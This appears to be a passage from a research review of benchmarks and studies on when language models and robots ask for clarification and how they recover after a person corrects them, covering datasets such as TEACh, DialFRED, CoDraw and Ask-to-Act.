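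Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied records of people using chat models. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. Human assistants in a comparison dataset also asked in only 2% of their turns, which weakens the evidence that models ask too rarely. A more telling difference is that users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model, but in 3% with a human assistant.

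The same study introduced Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 real opening messages. About a quarter need no question, and the rest need a clarification request or a follow-up. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded appropriately to 96% of the messages that needed no question and to 2% of the others. Their average score was 23%, about what a model that never asked would get, and below the 33% expected from random choice. Some labels are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, though many people would be happy with a general answer.

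A model can also recognise ambiguity without asking about it. Su and Cardie (2026, *Knowing but Not Showing*) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mixture of clear and ambiguous factual questions. Most models identified more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but none requested clarification on more than about 5% of them when simply asked to answer. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at recognising ambiguity than the first figure suggests.

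More recent models ask more often, but they differ widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models on underspecified office tasks with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Asking more often didn't always reflect better judgement. In a related test, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything.

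The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* ran its five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and context. On underspecified tasks, the models asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Moving a model into a robot's control system is a much bigger change than switching harnesses. The robot that Lin and colleagues built could no longer hold a dialogue after movement training altered its language component. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands, though it hasn't yet tested its remedy on moving robots.

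### Rewarding too many questions

If a test contained only ambiguous instructions and gave a point for every question the agent asked, the best strategy would be to ask every time. Robots that did this would annoy people and could still fail at their tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software tasks, warns that extra questions can waste users' effort without improving the result. In *InteractComp*, GPT-4o-mini asked questions in 74% of its rounds, more than any other model, but answered only 7% of the problems correctly.

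A fair test therefore needs clear instructions as well as ambiguous ones. *SG-CoT* (2026) counts an ambiguous instruction as a success if the robot asks for clarification, and a clear one only if the robot carries out the right actions. If half the instructions are clear and half are ambiguous, a robot that never asks and one that always asks both score at most 50%, so a robot has to tell the two kinds apart to score higher.

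The clear and ambiguous instructions also need to be otherwise alike, or a robot could learn to ask whenever a task looks unfamiliar. *CATWAY* uses 171 matched pairs from AmbiK and leaves out pairs that offer a choice between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would just pick one. It also includes tasks written in four versions: clear, ambiguous, impossible and unsafe.

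Counting questions isn't enough even when a test includes both complete and incomplete requests. *CLEAT* used such a set of written requests and reports that methods with similar rates of asking on the incomplete ones could differ substantially in how well they judged when a question was needed. The CLEAT method asked on 85.6% of the incomplete requests and made the right decision on 84.0% of the whole set.

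## What recorded human dialogue can and cannot test

Researchers have recorded thousands of conversations in which one person tells another what to do in a simulated kitchen, a block world or a drawing game, and the second person asks when something is unclear. The instructions are ambiguous fairly often, because the people giving them knew what they wanted and had to put it into words. But most benchmarks that use these recordings either give the agent a conversation in which a person has already asked the questions, or have it predict when that person asked.

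### Finished conversations

For *TEACh*, Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues paired crowd workers to do chores in a simulated home. One worker, the commander, knew the chore and could look up where everything was. The other, the follower, controlled the simulated body and learned about the chore only from the commander's typed messages. The dataset contains 3,047 successful sessions and cost about $105,000 to collect. A session averages about 14 messages, five of them from the follower. In a typical exchange, the commander asks for coffee in a clean mug, the follower asks how many, and the commander says one.

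TEACh has three benchmarks. In Trajectory from Dialogue, the agent receives the whole conversation before it starts the chore, including the fact that the commander wants one coffee. For Execution from Dialogue History, Padmakumar and colleagues cut each recording into shorter episodes at the messages. The agent receives everything said and done so far and has to act until the next message. If the human follower stopped to ask something, the episode ends there, and the question appears in the history of a later episode.

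Only Two-Agent Task Completion lets the agent talk. One model plays the commander, another plays the follower, and both can write messages. This tests asking, but the follower's good question still needs a good answer from the commander, and the success rate doesn't show which model failed.

A finished conversation could at least test whether an agent uses the answers. In *Don't Copy the Teacher*, Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) picked out the tasks in which the human follower had taken an object from a closed container such as a cupboard, since a person would normally have to ask where it was. These made up 23% to 25% of the validation tasks. The three models they tested completed at most 9.6% of them, and never by using the answer. There were few successes to examine, so this result is weaker evidence about the models than it looks. But any agent can pass without using the answer. An agent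 told that the fork is in the cabinet beside the fridge can pick up a different fork from the table.

The human follower isn't a reliable model for which actions to take, either. Execution from Dialogue History checks whether the agent made the same changes as the person, but Min and colleagues found that more than a third of the validation recordings included changes that nothing in the conversation called for. An agent that makes the coffee but leaves the machine on fails if the person happened to switch it off afterwards.

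### Questions written to order

In *DialFRED*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) let the agent ask questions and get answers. They split and recombined the steps of ALFRED's chores into 25 kinds of short task and collected questions for 29,376 examples, assigning two crowd workers to each. Each worker watched a ten-second clip of the scene, read the instruction and chose a question that might help, such as where the pillow is, what it looks like or which way to turn. Workers could also type their own question, but the form had no option for not asking. They then watched a video of the task, used it to answer their own question and said whether the question had been necessary.

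Nobody in this procedure had to carry out the task or decide whether to bother another person. The two workers' choices agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

In the benchmark itself, a program answers the agent's questions from the simulator's records, with sentences like "The knife is silver and made of metal." Gao and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate the workers' choices, then let it practise. It earned 1 point for completing a task and lost 0.05 for each question, 0.1 for each question the program couldn't answer, and 0.01 for each step. The table gives results in rooms that the agents hadn't seen.

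| Agent | Success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 18.3% | 0 |
| Asks at random at the start | 27.9% | 0.81 |
| Asks at random when unsure | 29.5% | 0.52 |
| Gets every answer at the start | 32.0% | 3.24 |
| Trained to ask, at the start only | 32.7% | 0.37 |
| Trained to ask, at any time | 33.6% | 0.71 |

Random questions account for 9.6 of the 15.3 points between the top and bottom rows, so much of the benefit comes from having any extra information. But the agent that could ask only at the start did better than the one that asked at random, and it asked fewer than half as many questions. This suggests that it had learned something about which questions were worth the penalty.

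About 65% of the questions DialFRED's trained agent asked were about where an object was, and 14% were about what an object looked like. Asking "Where is the fork?" can resolve an ambiguity when there are two forks, but the answer also helps a weak agent that has a clear instruction. DialFRED's success rate doesn't separate these cases, so it tests whether an agent can ask for help, but only partly tests whether it can ask what an instruction means.

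*ELBA* (Shen, Bis and colleagues, 2023) added questions to TEACh's Execution from Dialogue History task. The agent considers asking a question when its uncertainty about the next action passes a threshold. It drafts several questions with answers, picks a pair that suits the situation, and "asks" the question if adding the pair to its history makes it less uncertain. Some answers come from templates filled in with help from the simulator, and others from the agent's own prediction of what it should do next.

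Predicted answers may help the agent organise what it knows, but it can't learn from them which mug the commander wants. They can also be wrong. In one failure, the agent answered its own question by saying that a white table was black, then went to a black object. Success in unfamiliar rooms rose from 4.9% to 5.7%. One version asked an average of 44 questions per task, whereas TEACh's human followers typed about five messages of any kind per session.

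### Builders and drawers

The other well-known recordings come from construction games. The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus has 509 conversations between an architect, who can see a target structure, and a builder, who places the blocks. Early work on the corpus scored only the building. In *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022) sorted the builders' 4,904 messages into eight types. About 19% were questions about an instruction, such as "What color?", and another 5% were about the task as a whole, such as "What's next?" A further 21% checked work already done, as in "Is this the cross you wanted?" Shi and colleagues then trained a model to predict, at each point, whether the builder would build, ask for clarification or say something else.

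IGLU, a series of competitions with a similar block world, began with full conversations, but they were slow to collect. The median game took about an hour, and the 47 completed games contain only 126 clarifying questions. Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023) therefore simplified the procedure in *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration*. One worker built something for a minute and described it in an instruction. A second worker then either tried to follow the instruction or marked it as unclear and wrote a question. The second worker had one chance to ask, and nobody replied.

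Of the 8,136 instructions collected this way, the second worker marked 13% as unclear. Many of these are good examples of the ambiguity that robot benchmarks lack. One worker wrote an instruction to destroy "the 3 stacked red blocks" when the stack had four, and the second worker asked which three. The writers weren't trying to be ambiguous, and they knew someone else would have to rebuild the structure from their words.

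CoDraw is a drawing game with 9,993 recorded dialogues. A teller describes a clip-art scene, and a drawer, who can't see it, tries to recreate it from a gallery of 28 pictures. The teller can look at the drawing only once. Madureira and Schlangen (2023), in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, found 8,807 clarification requests among the drawers' messages. The dataset's original drawing models never used these requests because its creators had removed everything the drawer said, which they called the "silent drawer" setup. Madureira and Schlangen restored the messages and proposed a task in which a model predicts at each turn whether the drawer asked for clarification.

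| Test | What the agent does | Can it ask and get an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| TEACh, Execution from Dialogue History | Continues from a recorded conversation | No |
| TEACh, Trajectory from Dialogue | Acts on a complete conversation | No |
| TEACh, Two-Agent Task Completion | Talks and acts | Yes, from another model |
| DialFRED | Asks and acts | Yes, from a program |
| Minecraft, building | Predicts the builder's actions | No |
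| Minecraft, learning to ask | Predicts whether the builder asked | No |
| IGLU, when to ask | Predicts whether a worker marked the instruction unclear | No |
| CoDraw, original | Draws from the teller's messages | No |
| CoDraw, when to ask | Predicts whether the drawer asked | No |

### How often people ask

*Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) reports that clarification requests make up about 4% of turns in spontaneous conversation and up to 11% when one person is instructing another. The higher figure comes from CoDraw and counts only the drawer's turns. Since the two players alternate, the share of all turns is half that, or about 5.7%. In the Minecraft corpus, questions about an instruction also make up about 5.7% of both players' messages. People following instructions probably do ask more often than people chatting, but part of the difference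 between 4% and 11% may come from counting only the drawer's turns.

The rate is lower still in *Portal 2*, a puzzle game in which neither player is in charge. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* reports 532 clarification requests among 24,500 utterances, or about 2.2%. This figure is rough because GPT-4o assigned the labels, which often differed from those of human annotators.

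The average also hides large differences between conversations. In CoDraw, 59% of the dialogues contain no clarification requests, while in the rest about one drawer message in four is a request. Some tellers may have been clearer than others, and some drawers may have been unwilling to ask. A drawer who guessed where a tree should go and typed "ok" looks the same in the data as one who knew.

So the absence of a question is poor evidence that an instruction was clear. Madureira and Schlangen note that the crowd workers seemed to have little incentive to make perfect drawings. Under the earlier rule for asking, they had little reason to ask, because a mistake did almost no harm and typing a question took time. A household robot that copied these workers would learn to take only as much care as people take over clip art, even in tasks where mistakes do more harm.

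The requests themselves are more useful, because a designer could use them to write realistic questions or to build a simulated user that understands them. Madureira and Schlangen (2023, *Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?*) annotated the same games a second time, recording what each request was about and how the drawer phrased it. Most were yes-or-no questions, but some were statements ("i don't see a baseball available") or commands ("describe the boy please"). Position, size, direction, relations between objects, and a person's pose or expression each came up in roughly a fifth of the requests. Questions about which object the teller meant, such as "which tree? apple or bushy tree?", were less common. About 80% of requests concerned the instruction just before them, and 78% got an answer in the next message.

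### Predicting someone else's question

Several groups have trained models to predict when a person asked for clarification. On IGLU, Mohanty and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are real. On the Minecraft corpus, the model that Shi and colleagues trained recognised 63.8% of the turns on which the builder asked for clarification. On CoDraw, Madureira and Schlangen's first model had an average precision of about 0.35. Average precision measures how well a model ranks turns that contain a request above turns that don't. A random ranking would score about 0.11, the share of turns that contain a request.

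These scores date from 2022 to 2024 and belong to small models, so they are weak evidence of what a current model could do. Some are also less impressive than they look. The Minecraft model's overall accuracy was 80%, but a model that always predicted "build" would have scored 75%. Based on the error rates Shi and colleagues report, the Minecraft model flagged about 309 turns as needing clarification, but the builder had asked for it on only 104 of them.

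The IGLU scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. Madureira and Schlangen describe the competition's leading score, 0.75, as an average over clear and unclear instructions, weighted by how common each is. On the full dataset, a model that called every instruction clear would get 0.81 by that measure. The competition's test set may have had a different mix, and we can't tell whether 0.75 is good without knowing that mix. A language model given only the instruction scored 0.732, and adding a description of the blocks raised this only to 0.761, even though whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the scene.

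Even a perfect score would show only that the model can predict somebody else's behaviour. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, call this the overhearer problem. Psychologists who study conversation find that participants understand more than people who merely listen in, because participants can shape the conversation as it goes. An overhearer who is confused can't ask a question and has to work out what the others meant from an exchange designed for somebody else. A model trained on transcripts is in the same position. It has no drawing of its own to finish, and if it predicts a question, it never gets the answer.

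Different people also ask at different points. If Alice says, "Magpies are building a nest outside!", one listener might say "Awesome!" and another "Building what?", and neither is mistaken. To test this variation, Madureira and Schlangen showed three people the same 90 moments from CoDraw games. Half of those moments had led to a clarification request in the original game. Each person saw the conversation and the drawing so far, decided what to do next, and wrote a question if they needed one.

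The three hardly agreed on when to ask. One asked at 36% of the moments and another at 85%. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement, and it fell to 0.02 when the original player's decision was included as a fourth opinion. Their average F1 against the original players was 0.51, whereas asking at all 90 moments would have scored 0.67.

This was a pilot with a convenience sample, and the 0.51 can't be compared directly with models' F1 scores on the full dataset (up to 0.41), where requests are much rarer. But if people given the same information are this bad at guessing when a player asked, a model's low score doesn't show that it has poor judgement. The model might have asked a sensible question when the player happened not to, and the benchmark would count that as an error.

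The three annotators may have agreed that the teller had left out the size of the tree and differed only over whether it was worth asking about, so their disagreement doesn't make ambiguity a matter of taste. Madureira and Schlangen distinguish everything that somebody could reasonably clarify about an utterance from what a particular listener needs to clarify, and recordings contain only the questions that one listener chose to ask.

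### Does acting help a model learn when to ask?

An obvious remedy is to train the model to act. A drawer asks about the tree because they have to put it somewhere, so a model that also learns to place the tree might learn when it needs to ask. Madureira and Schlangen tested this idea in *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* by comparing three kinds of model. An overhearer read the dialogue and learned only to predict when the drawer would ask a question. An action-taker learned only to predict the drawer's actions, such as adding, moving or resizing a picture, and a combined model learned both. All three could see the drawer's gallery. This matters because a drawer with only one tree has no need to ask which tree.

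They had three hypotheses:

1. A model that also learns to act will predict more accurately when the drawer asks.
2. A model trained only to act will be less certain of its actions at the points where the drawer asks.
3. A model that has learned to act will predict more accurately what the drawer asks about, given that the drawer asks something.

The evidence was too weak to support the first. The overhearer's average precision was 0.38, and the combined models scored between 0.38 and 0.39. A variant that saw the drawing both before and after the drawer's actions, and so only had to detect them, reached 0.42. Madureira and Schlangen had also made several improvements to their earlier model's design and expected a clear gain, but the score rose only from 0.35 to 0.38.

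The second hypothesis held, but the model's certainty by itself was no better than guessing at predicting when the drawer asked, because its values on turns with and without questions overlapped so much. Certainty about an object was the probability of acting on it minus the probability of leaving it alone, so a 50% chance of acting gives 0 and a 95% chance gives 0.9. The model's lowest certainty about any object in a turn averaged 0.36 when the drawer asked and 0.53 otherwise.

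The experiment shows that the model's uncertainty doesn't match the drawer's questions. That isn't direct evidence against robots such as KnowNo, which ask when their own confidence is low, because a weak model may need to ask where a person wouldn't. The recordings can't show whether questions based on the model's uncertainty would have improved the drawing, because nobody answered the model.

The third hypothesis had stronger support. When the models were given the information that the drawer had asked a question, the overhearer identified which objects the question was about with an average precision of 0.70, and learning to act raised this to 0.75. So models can learn some of the pattern in what people ask about from these data, even though it is hard to predict whether people will ask.

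Madureira and Schlangen acknowledge that more powerful models might do better, but they doubt that imitation is the right approach, since the recordings mix the habits of many players. They recommend letting models learn by playing and judging them by how well the game goes. In the paper on overhearing, they also suggest showing people several possible questions at each point in the recordings and asking which would be acceptable, so that a benchmark wouldn't penalise a sensible question merely because the original player didn't ask it.

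A test on recorded dialogue still wouldn't show whether the agent could use the answer to its question. That requires replies to questions that no one asked in the original game. CoDraw makes this easier because it stores the scene that the teller was describing. If a model asks whether the tree is large, a program could look up the answer.

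## Recovering from a misunderstanding after acting

A robot asks for clarification only if it registers some doubt, and many misunderstandings begin without any. Suppose there are two cups in the kitchen and the robot gives the red one a probability of 0.95, so it doesn't ask:

1. The person says, "Bring the cup."
2. The robot lifts the red one.
3. The person says, "No, the one by the sink."

The third turn is a third-position repair, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding that the listener's response has revealed. In conversation analysts' account, as summarised in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), the instruction comes in first position, the response in second position shows how the listener understood it, and the speaker can correct that understanding in third position before it leads to further action. Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024), in *Repairs in a Block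 World*, add a fourth turn, in which the listener responds to the original request again. Here, the robot would put down the red cup and fetch the other one.

A listener who asks "Which cup?" starts a second-position repair. The speaker has to start a third-position repair, because the listener doesn't know that anything is wrong.

Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, distinguish three sources of misunderstanding. The instruction may be ambiguous, the robot may have misjudged the scene (mistaking an apple for a tomato, for example), or the person may have misspoken (saying "red" but meaning "green"). Better judgement about when to ask would help with ambiguity, but a robot that has misjudged the scene or been told the wrong colour may have no reason to ask.

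The correction also means little on its own. In one of Röder and Eppe's examples, a table holds a green cube, a green cuboid and a red cube. The person tells the robot to "grasp the cube", the robot grasps the red one, and the person says "actually, the green". The robot has to keep "grasp" and "cube" from the instruction and add the colour, or it may pick up the cuboid.

### Benotti and Blackburn's case for recovery

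In *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, Benotti and Blackburn argue that recovering from mistakes together is part of understanding language. Partners in a conversation build common ground, the set of commitments they have agreed on, by giving each other evidence of whether they understand. A nod or a "yes" is positive evidence, while "No, the one by the sink" is negative evidence, which shows that they still have something to settle. Human perception and memory are unreliable, so first interpretations are often wrong, and people negotiate to keep their meanings aligned. A system that can't negotiate in this way therefore lacks part of what understanding involves, however accurate its first interpretations are.

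They support this with research on infants. If a one-year-old asks for a doll and a frustrated adult hands over all the toys, the child may still pick out the doll and repeat "doll!" A benchmark would count the episode as a success once the toys arrived, but the child also wants the adult to understand the request.

The chatbots that Benotti and Blackburn tried in 2020 handled corrections badly. A text adventure game described a purse as holding seven coins and then eighty-one. When asked how many there really were, the program went on with the story. Another chatbot, BlenderBot, mistook a question about itself for one about the 3D software Blender. When told of the mistake, it replied "Oh, I see", but soon afterwards said it liked using Blender to make 3D models. BlenderBot had learned from Reddit conversations, which contain plenty of corrections, so exposure to corrections wasn't enough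 to teach it to handle them. A current chat model would probably manage both exchanges, but the BlenderBot example shows why a test has to check what a system does after it acknowledges a correction.

Benotti and Blackburn advise designers to "focus on error recovery, not error avoidance". Designers should find out what a system can't do and let users see it, so that users can adapt. Benotti and Blackburn also propose measuring, alongside accuracy on a fixed dataset, how many mistakes a system can't recover from when a person, possibly a hostile one, interacts with it.

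The advice doesn't suit irreversible actions, such as emptying the wrong cup into the sink. Benotti and Blackburn suggest in their other 2021 paper that people ask more questions before taking such actions. The recorded players who asked most often were those in the game set in a virtual building, and they had also been told that pressing wrong buttons would reduce their pay.

The proposed measure does not account for how much work the person has to do. A robot that finds the right cup after six corrections counts as having recovered, even though its owner may give up before the sixth. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) instead counts the additional interactions a system needs to reach the right target, and sets the number to infinity if it never does. A single failure makes the average infinite, so a benchmark would need to report separately how often a robot recovers and how many interactions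 it needs when it does.

### The objections

Benotti and Blackburn list several possible objections without answering them, for lack of space. The practical ones are that new dialogue datasets are expensive and old ones are too small for deep learning. TEACh did cost about $105,000, but a narrower dataset can be much cheaper. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues paid crowd workers $1.80 for a batch of four short dialogues. Small datasets are also less of a problem now that researchers can start from pretrained models, and a test set can be smaller than a training set.

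A theoretical objection is that much coherent dialogue doesn't depend on earlier turns, and that small talk may not need this kind of negotiation even if joint tasks do. This may limit the argument as an account of all conversation, but it hardly weakens it for household robots, which carry out joint tasks. A correction like "actually, the green" makes no sense without the earlier turns.

The first technical objection is that programs can't automatically identify which remarks signal understanding or misunderstanding. This problem mostly disappears in a simulated test, because the program running the test has the goal and a record of each correction it sent. The second objection is that models can learn some of this negotiation without representing it explicitly. That is probably right, but it concerns how to build a system, and the proposed measure counts only whether the system recovers.

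### Why a silent benchmark can't measure recovery

Suppose two robots each misunderstand 20 of 100 instructions and carry out the other 80 perfectly. The first always recovers when corrected, and the second never does. Both score 80% on a test that gives no corrections. If the test gives one correction after each wrong action, the first robot scores 100% and the second still scores 80%.

In LIBERO, if the robot lifts the wrong bowl, the episode continues with no dialogue until the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time. The blocks-and-apple test in ProGAL-VLA counts reaching for any block as failure when the instruction is ambiguous, so a correction would come too late to affect the score. *DeRail* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks typically give one instruction at the start and assume that it won't change.

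Recorded dialogue doesn't show whether a model can recover from its own misunderstandings, because of the overhearer problem. The corrections in a recording respond to the original player's mistakes, and a model under test makes different ones.

### Pointing at the wrong block

Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues built a dataset of dialogues in which people correct a robot. Crowd workers looked at a virtual table of blocks that were hard to tell apart and told the robot which block to move and where to put it. The robot pointed at a block or a location to check its choice, and the worker corrected it if it was wrong. A script made the robot's choices and got 70% of them right. The 795 dialogues contain 629 corrections about which block to pick up and 635 about where to put it.

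Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues tested how good the instructions were by having 22 people take the robot's role and use the recorded instructions and corrections to make its choices. The table compares how well these people and three models chose the block to move.

| | Right block from the instruction | Right block after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 50% |
| LLaVA, trained for the task | 16% | 60% |
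| Idefics2, trained for the task | 21% | 43% |

There were ten blocks, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time, or 11% once the robot knew that one choice was wrong. The models therefore used the corrections for much more than ruling out one block. But they may not have understood the original request. Many corrections were relative to where the robot was pointing, such as "just left of there", so a model could sometimes find the right block from the gesture and the correction alone. That may be how LLaVA reached 60% after corrections despite scoring only 16% on instructions.

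The usual way of training these models also made recovery harder. Each training example contained an instruction, a wrong choice, a correction and the right choice, and standard training teaches a model to reproduce the entire sequence, including the wrong choice. When Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues trained the models only on the final answer, accuracy after corrections rose from 44% to 54% for LLaVA and from 26% to 47% for Idefics2 on the full test set. Training this way mostly didn't help the models work out where to put the block.

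These models date from 2024, and the set-up limits what the results show. The mistakes were scripted, so the models were correcting errors they hadn't made, which may be easier or harder than correcting their own. The scripted robot also obeyed every correction, however badly phrased, so workers never found out that they had been unclear. In a real exchange, they might have to correct the robot a second time.

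### Changing course in mid-movement

The robot in the block world had only pointed, but a robot that has already moved its arm has to interpret the correction and then continue from an unfamiliar position, perhaps holding the wrong object.

Röder and Eppe trained a simulated robot arm to do both. A program watched the arm and issued a correction when it interacted with the wrong object. The correction was then added to the end of the original instruction, and the combined text became the arm's goal. The arm received a reward of −1 at each step, or 0 once it had met the goal, so it learned to finish quickly. Half the episodes included corrections, and the other half had only plain instructions. The arm learned to use the corrections, though "not the red one" was slightly harder than a correction that named the right object. With two objects on the table, it could succeed by switching to the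 other object whenever a correction arrived. With three, it had to use what the correction said, and in the pushing task it needed millions of steps of practice before it did better than an agent that solved only the uncorrected episodes.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboThink*, tested corrections on LIBERO with two much stronger robot models. When the user changed the task after the robot had carried out three short runs of actions, the models completed the new task in 7% and 20% of episodes. When the user changed only the object ("the milk, not the butter"), they succeeded in 71% and 47%. Zhang and colleagues then had the robot undo its movements before starting the corrected task, by opening its gripper and repeating its past commands in reverse order and direction. Without further training, success rose to 91% and 100% on changed tasks, and to 100% for both models on changed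 objects. The models could evidently do the corrected tasks from a familiar starting position but often failed from the middle of another task.

A correction is harder to follow the later it arrives. *DeRail* reports that π0.5 succeeded in 90.0% of episodes when the instruction changed at step 10 but only 34.4% when it changed at step 25. On a physical arm, *Causeway* (2026) found that the success rate fell from 42.9% when the new instruction came as the arm approached an object to 14.3% when it came just before the grasp, with 35 trials at each point. *DeRail* attributes the problem to the training demonstrations, in which a gripper close to an object nearly always goes on to grasp it. Even a model given extra training on the instruction "remain still" often kept moving when that instruction arrived mid-task. This is worrying because people will expect a robot to obey "stop" above all other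 corrections.

*DeRail* partly remedies this. It compares the movement the model generates for the new instruction with what it would generate for a competing task, such as the old one, and exaggerates the difference. This raised success at step 25 from 34.4% to 44.4%, and from 5.8% to 54.6% on a different benchmark.

All of these later tests use a complete new instruction, such as "pick up the blue block", or have a separate language model write one, so the robot's controller doesn't have to work out what "the one by the sink" means. The tests also model a person who changes their mind, but the robot has the same physical problem after a misunderstanding.

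A robot that is bad at using corrections should ask more questions before acting. In the earlier three-cup example, a corrected guess was worth 0.8 and the threshold for asking was about 0.13, assuming that the robot always recovered. If it recovers only 47% of the time, and failure is worth nothing, L is −0.8 × 0.47, or about −0.38, and the threshold rises to about 0.42.

Undoing a movement can do damage too. A robot holding a full cup would drop it by opening its gripper to retrace its path. *CIRRA* (2026) tests whether a humanoid robot chooses the right moment to stop when a new instruction arrives during a task. Depending on what it is doing, the robot should stop at once, stop at the next safe point or finish first.

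Misunderstandings differ from failures of execution, in which the robot has the right goal but drops or misses the object. In *Spotter*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped two robot models after failed grasps and gave them three more attempts. The models corrected fewer than one failure in ten, even when a vision-language model had described what went wrong and what to do differently. After a misunderstanding, a correction like "No, the one by the sink" at least describes a task the robot may already know how to do.

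### People who don't complain

When nobody corrects a robot, it might still be able to read a misunderstanding in a person's face. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, using 240 videos of 40 participants talking to a robot about recipes. The robot made deliberate mistakes, such as interrupting, leaving out information or saying something irrelevant. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to show whether they had noticed a mistake, and they reported a mistake in 27.2% of exchanges.

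Janssens and colleagues trained models to predict these reports from the participants' faces. The best one scored 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method could recognise confusion, since it scored 0.78 on short clips of people looking exaggeratedly puzzled. Seventeen human raters watched 20 of the recorded exchanges without sound and classified 56% correctly, less than the 70% they would have scored by always answering "no mistake". So the participants had noticed the robot's errors but often hadn't shown it.

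The experiment probably made people less expressive than they would be at home, because they reported mistakes with a button, the robot didn't react to their reports, and nothing depended on the recipe. Someone watching a robot carry off the wrong cup at home has more reason to object and can do so in words. But people may also hold back with machines. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a study in which people started repairs less often when they knew their partner's words came from an artificial agent. A benchmark that corrects every mistake will therefore overstate how often a robot recovers in use.

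A robot can make corrections more likely by showing what it is about to do, as the block-world robot did by pointing. Janssens and colleagues recommend deliberately inviting feedback. Benotti and Blackburn cite a study in which people could reliably tell how uncertain a robot was from hesitations in its movements, so a robot may be able to signal uncertainty without speaking.

### When the robot needs the help

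Sometimes a robot detects a failure that a person has to fix, and the person must then understand the robot's request for help. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, studied this with a browser game in which some people wrote help requests on behalf of a robot and others tried to act on them. The tasks included driving the robot to a goal, finding an object and connecting two of the robot's parts. Listeners who saw reference information, such as labels on the parts, were called "experts", and those who did the same tasks without it were called "novices", regardless of skill.

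Across 1,302 trials, experts succeeded 76.2% of the time and novices 47.9%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the two groups didn't get the same mix of requests. On the 321 requests that went to both, experts succeeded 76.9% of the time and novices 60.1%.

The wording mattered most when listeners had to connect parts that had invented names like "Vornak" and "Torvin". Requests that used only the names worked for 88.9% of experts and 7.3% of novices. Requests that described the parts' appearance instead of naming them worked for 85.7% of experts and 68.8% of novices. A robot that doesn't know who is listening should therefore describe the part. However, the comparison doesn't prove that the descriptions made the difference, because the writers chose their own wording.

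Requests written by three language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, led to success for 73.9% of experts and 57.5% of novices. Ekpo and colleagues collected these results separately from those for requests written by people, so they don't show whether the models write better requests than people do. Listeners without the reference information had more trouble in both cases.

Ekpo and colleagues deliberately prevented listeners from asking questions, such as what a Vornak was, because a follow-up exchange could have made up for a poor request and hidden what was wrong with it.

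## What tests that require questions have found

In a few tests, neither the instruction nor the scene settles what the goal is, and the agent can ask. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of these tests, Ask-to-Act, built around a problem much like the three-cup kitchen. A user says "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" and has a particular green cup in mind. As the robot searches the simulated house, it finds two red cups, two green ones and a white one.

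### Fetching the right cup

The tasks cover five types of ambiguity:

- Appearance: the objects differ in colour, such as a blue, a white and an orange shoe.
- Location: they look alike but are in different places, such as red cups on two tables and a kitchen counter.
- Size: there is a large red bowl and a small red bowl.
- Appearance and location: the robot has to consider both to keep its questions few.
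- Size together with appearance or location: for example, there are large and small shoes in several colours on a cabinet and a sofa.

The robot can ask three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether the user means the red cup (or another description), whether the object is on a particular piece of furniture, and whether it is a particular size. A language model answers, and it is given the object the user wants and a text description of the whole house. Because the forms of question are fixed, Ramrakhya and colleagues could work out the answers in advance, which made long training runs practical. The robot chooses among 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up a named object, instead of controlling its own joints, so poor motor control hardly affects the result.

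Training used 63 scenes and 42 kinds of object, and testing used 20 other scenes. A second, harder test also required more questions than the training tasks did, for example by having three or four candidate objects where training had two. The table's last column gives the number of questions asked in the first test as a multiple of the minimum needed.

| Agent | What it knew of the house | Success, new scenes | Success, harder tasks | Questions asked |
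|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full text description | 56.1% | 47.3% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o, given examples | Full text description | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, given examples | Text, only for places explored | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | Camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 |
| Small model, supervised fine-tuning | Camera images | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 |
| Small model, rewarded for useful questions | Camera images | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |
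| Small model, rewarded for steps towards the goal | Camera images | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 |
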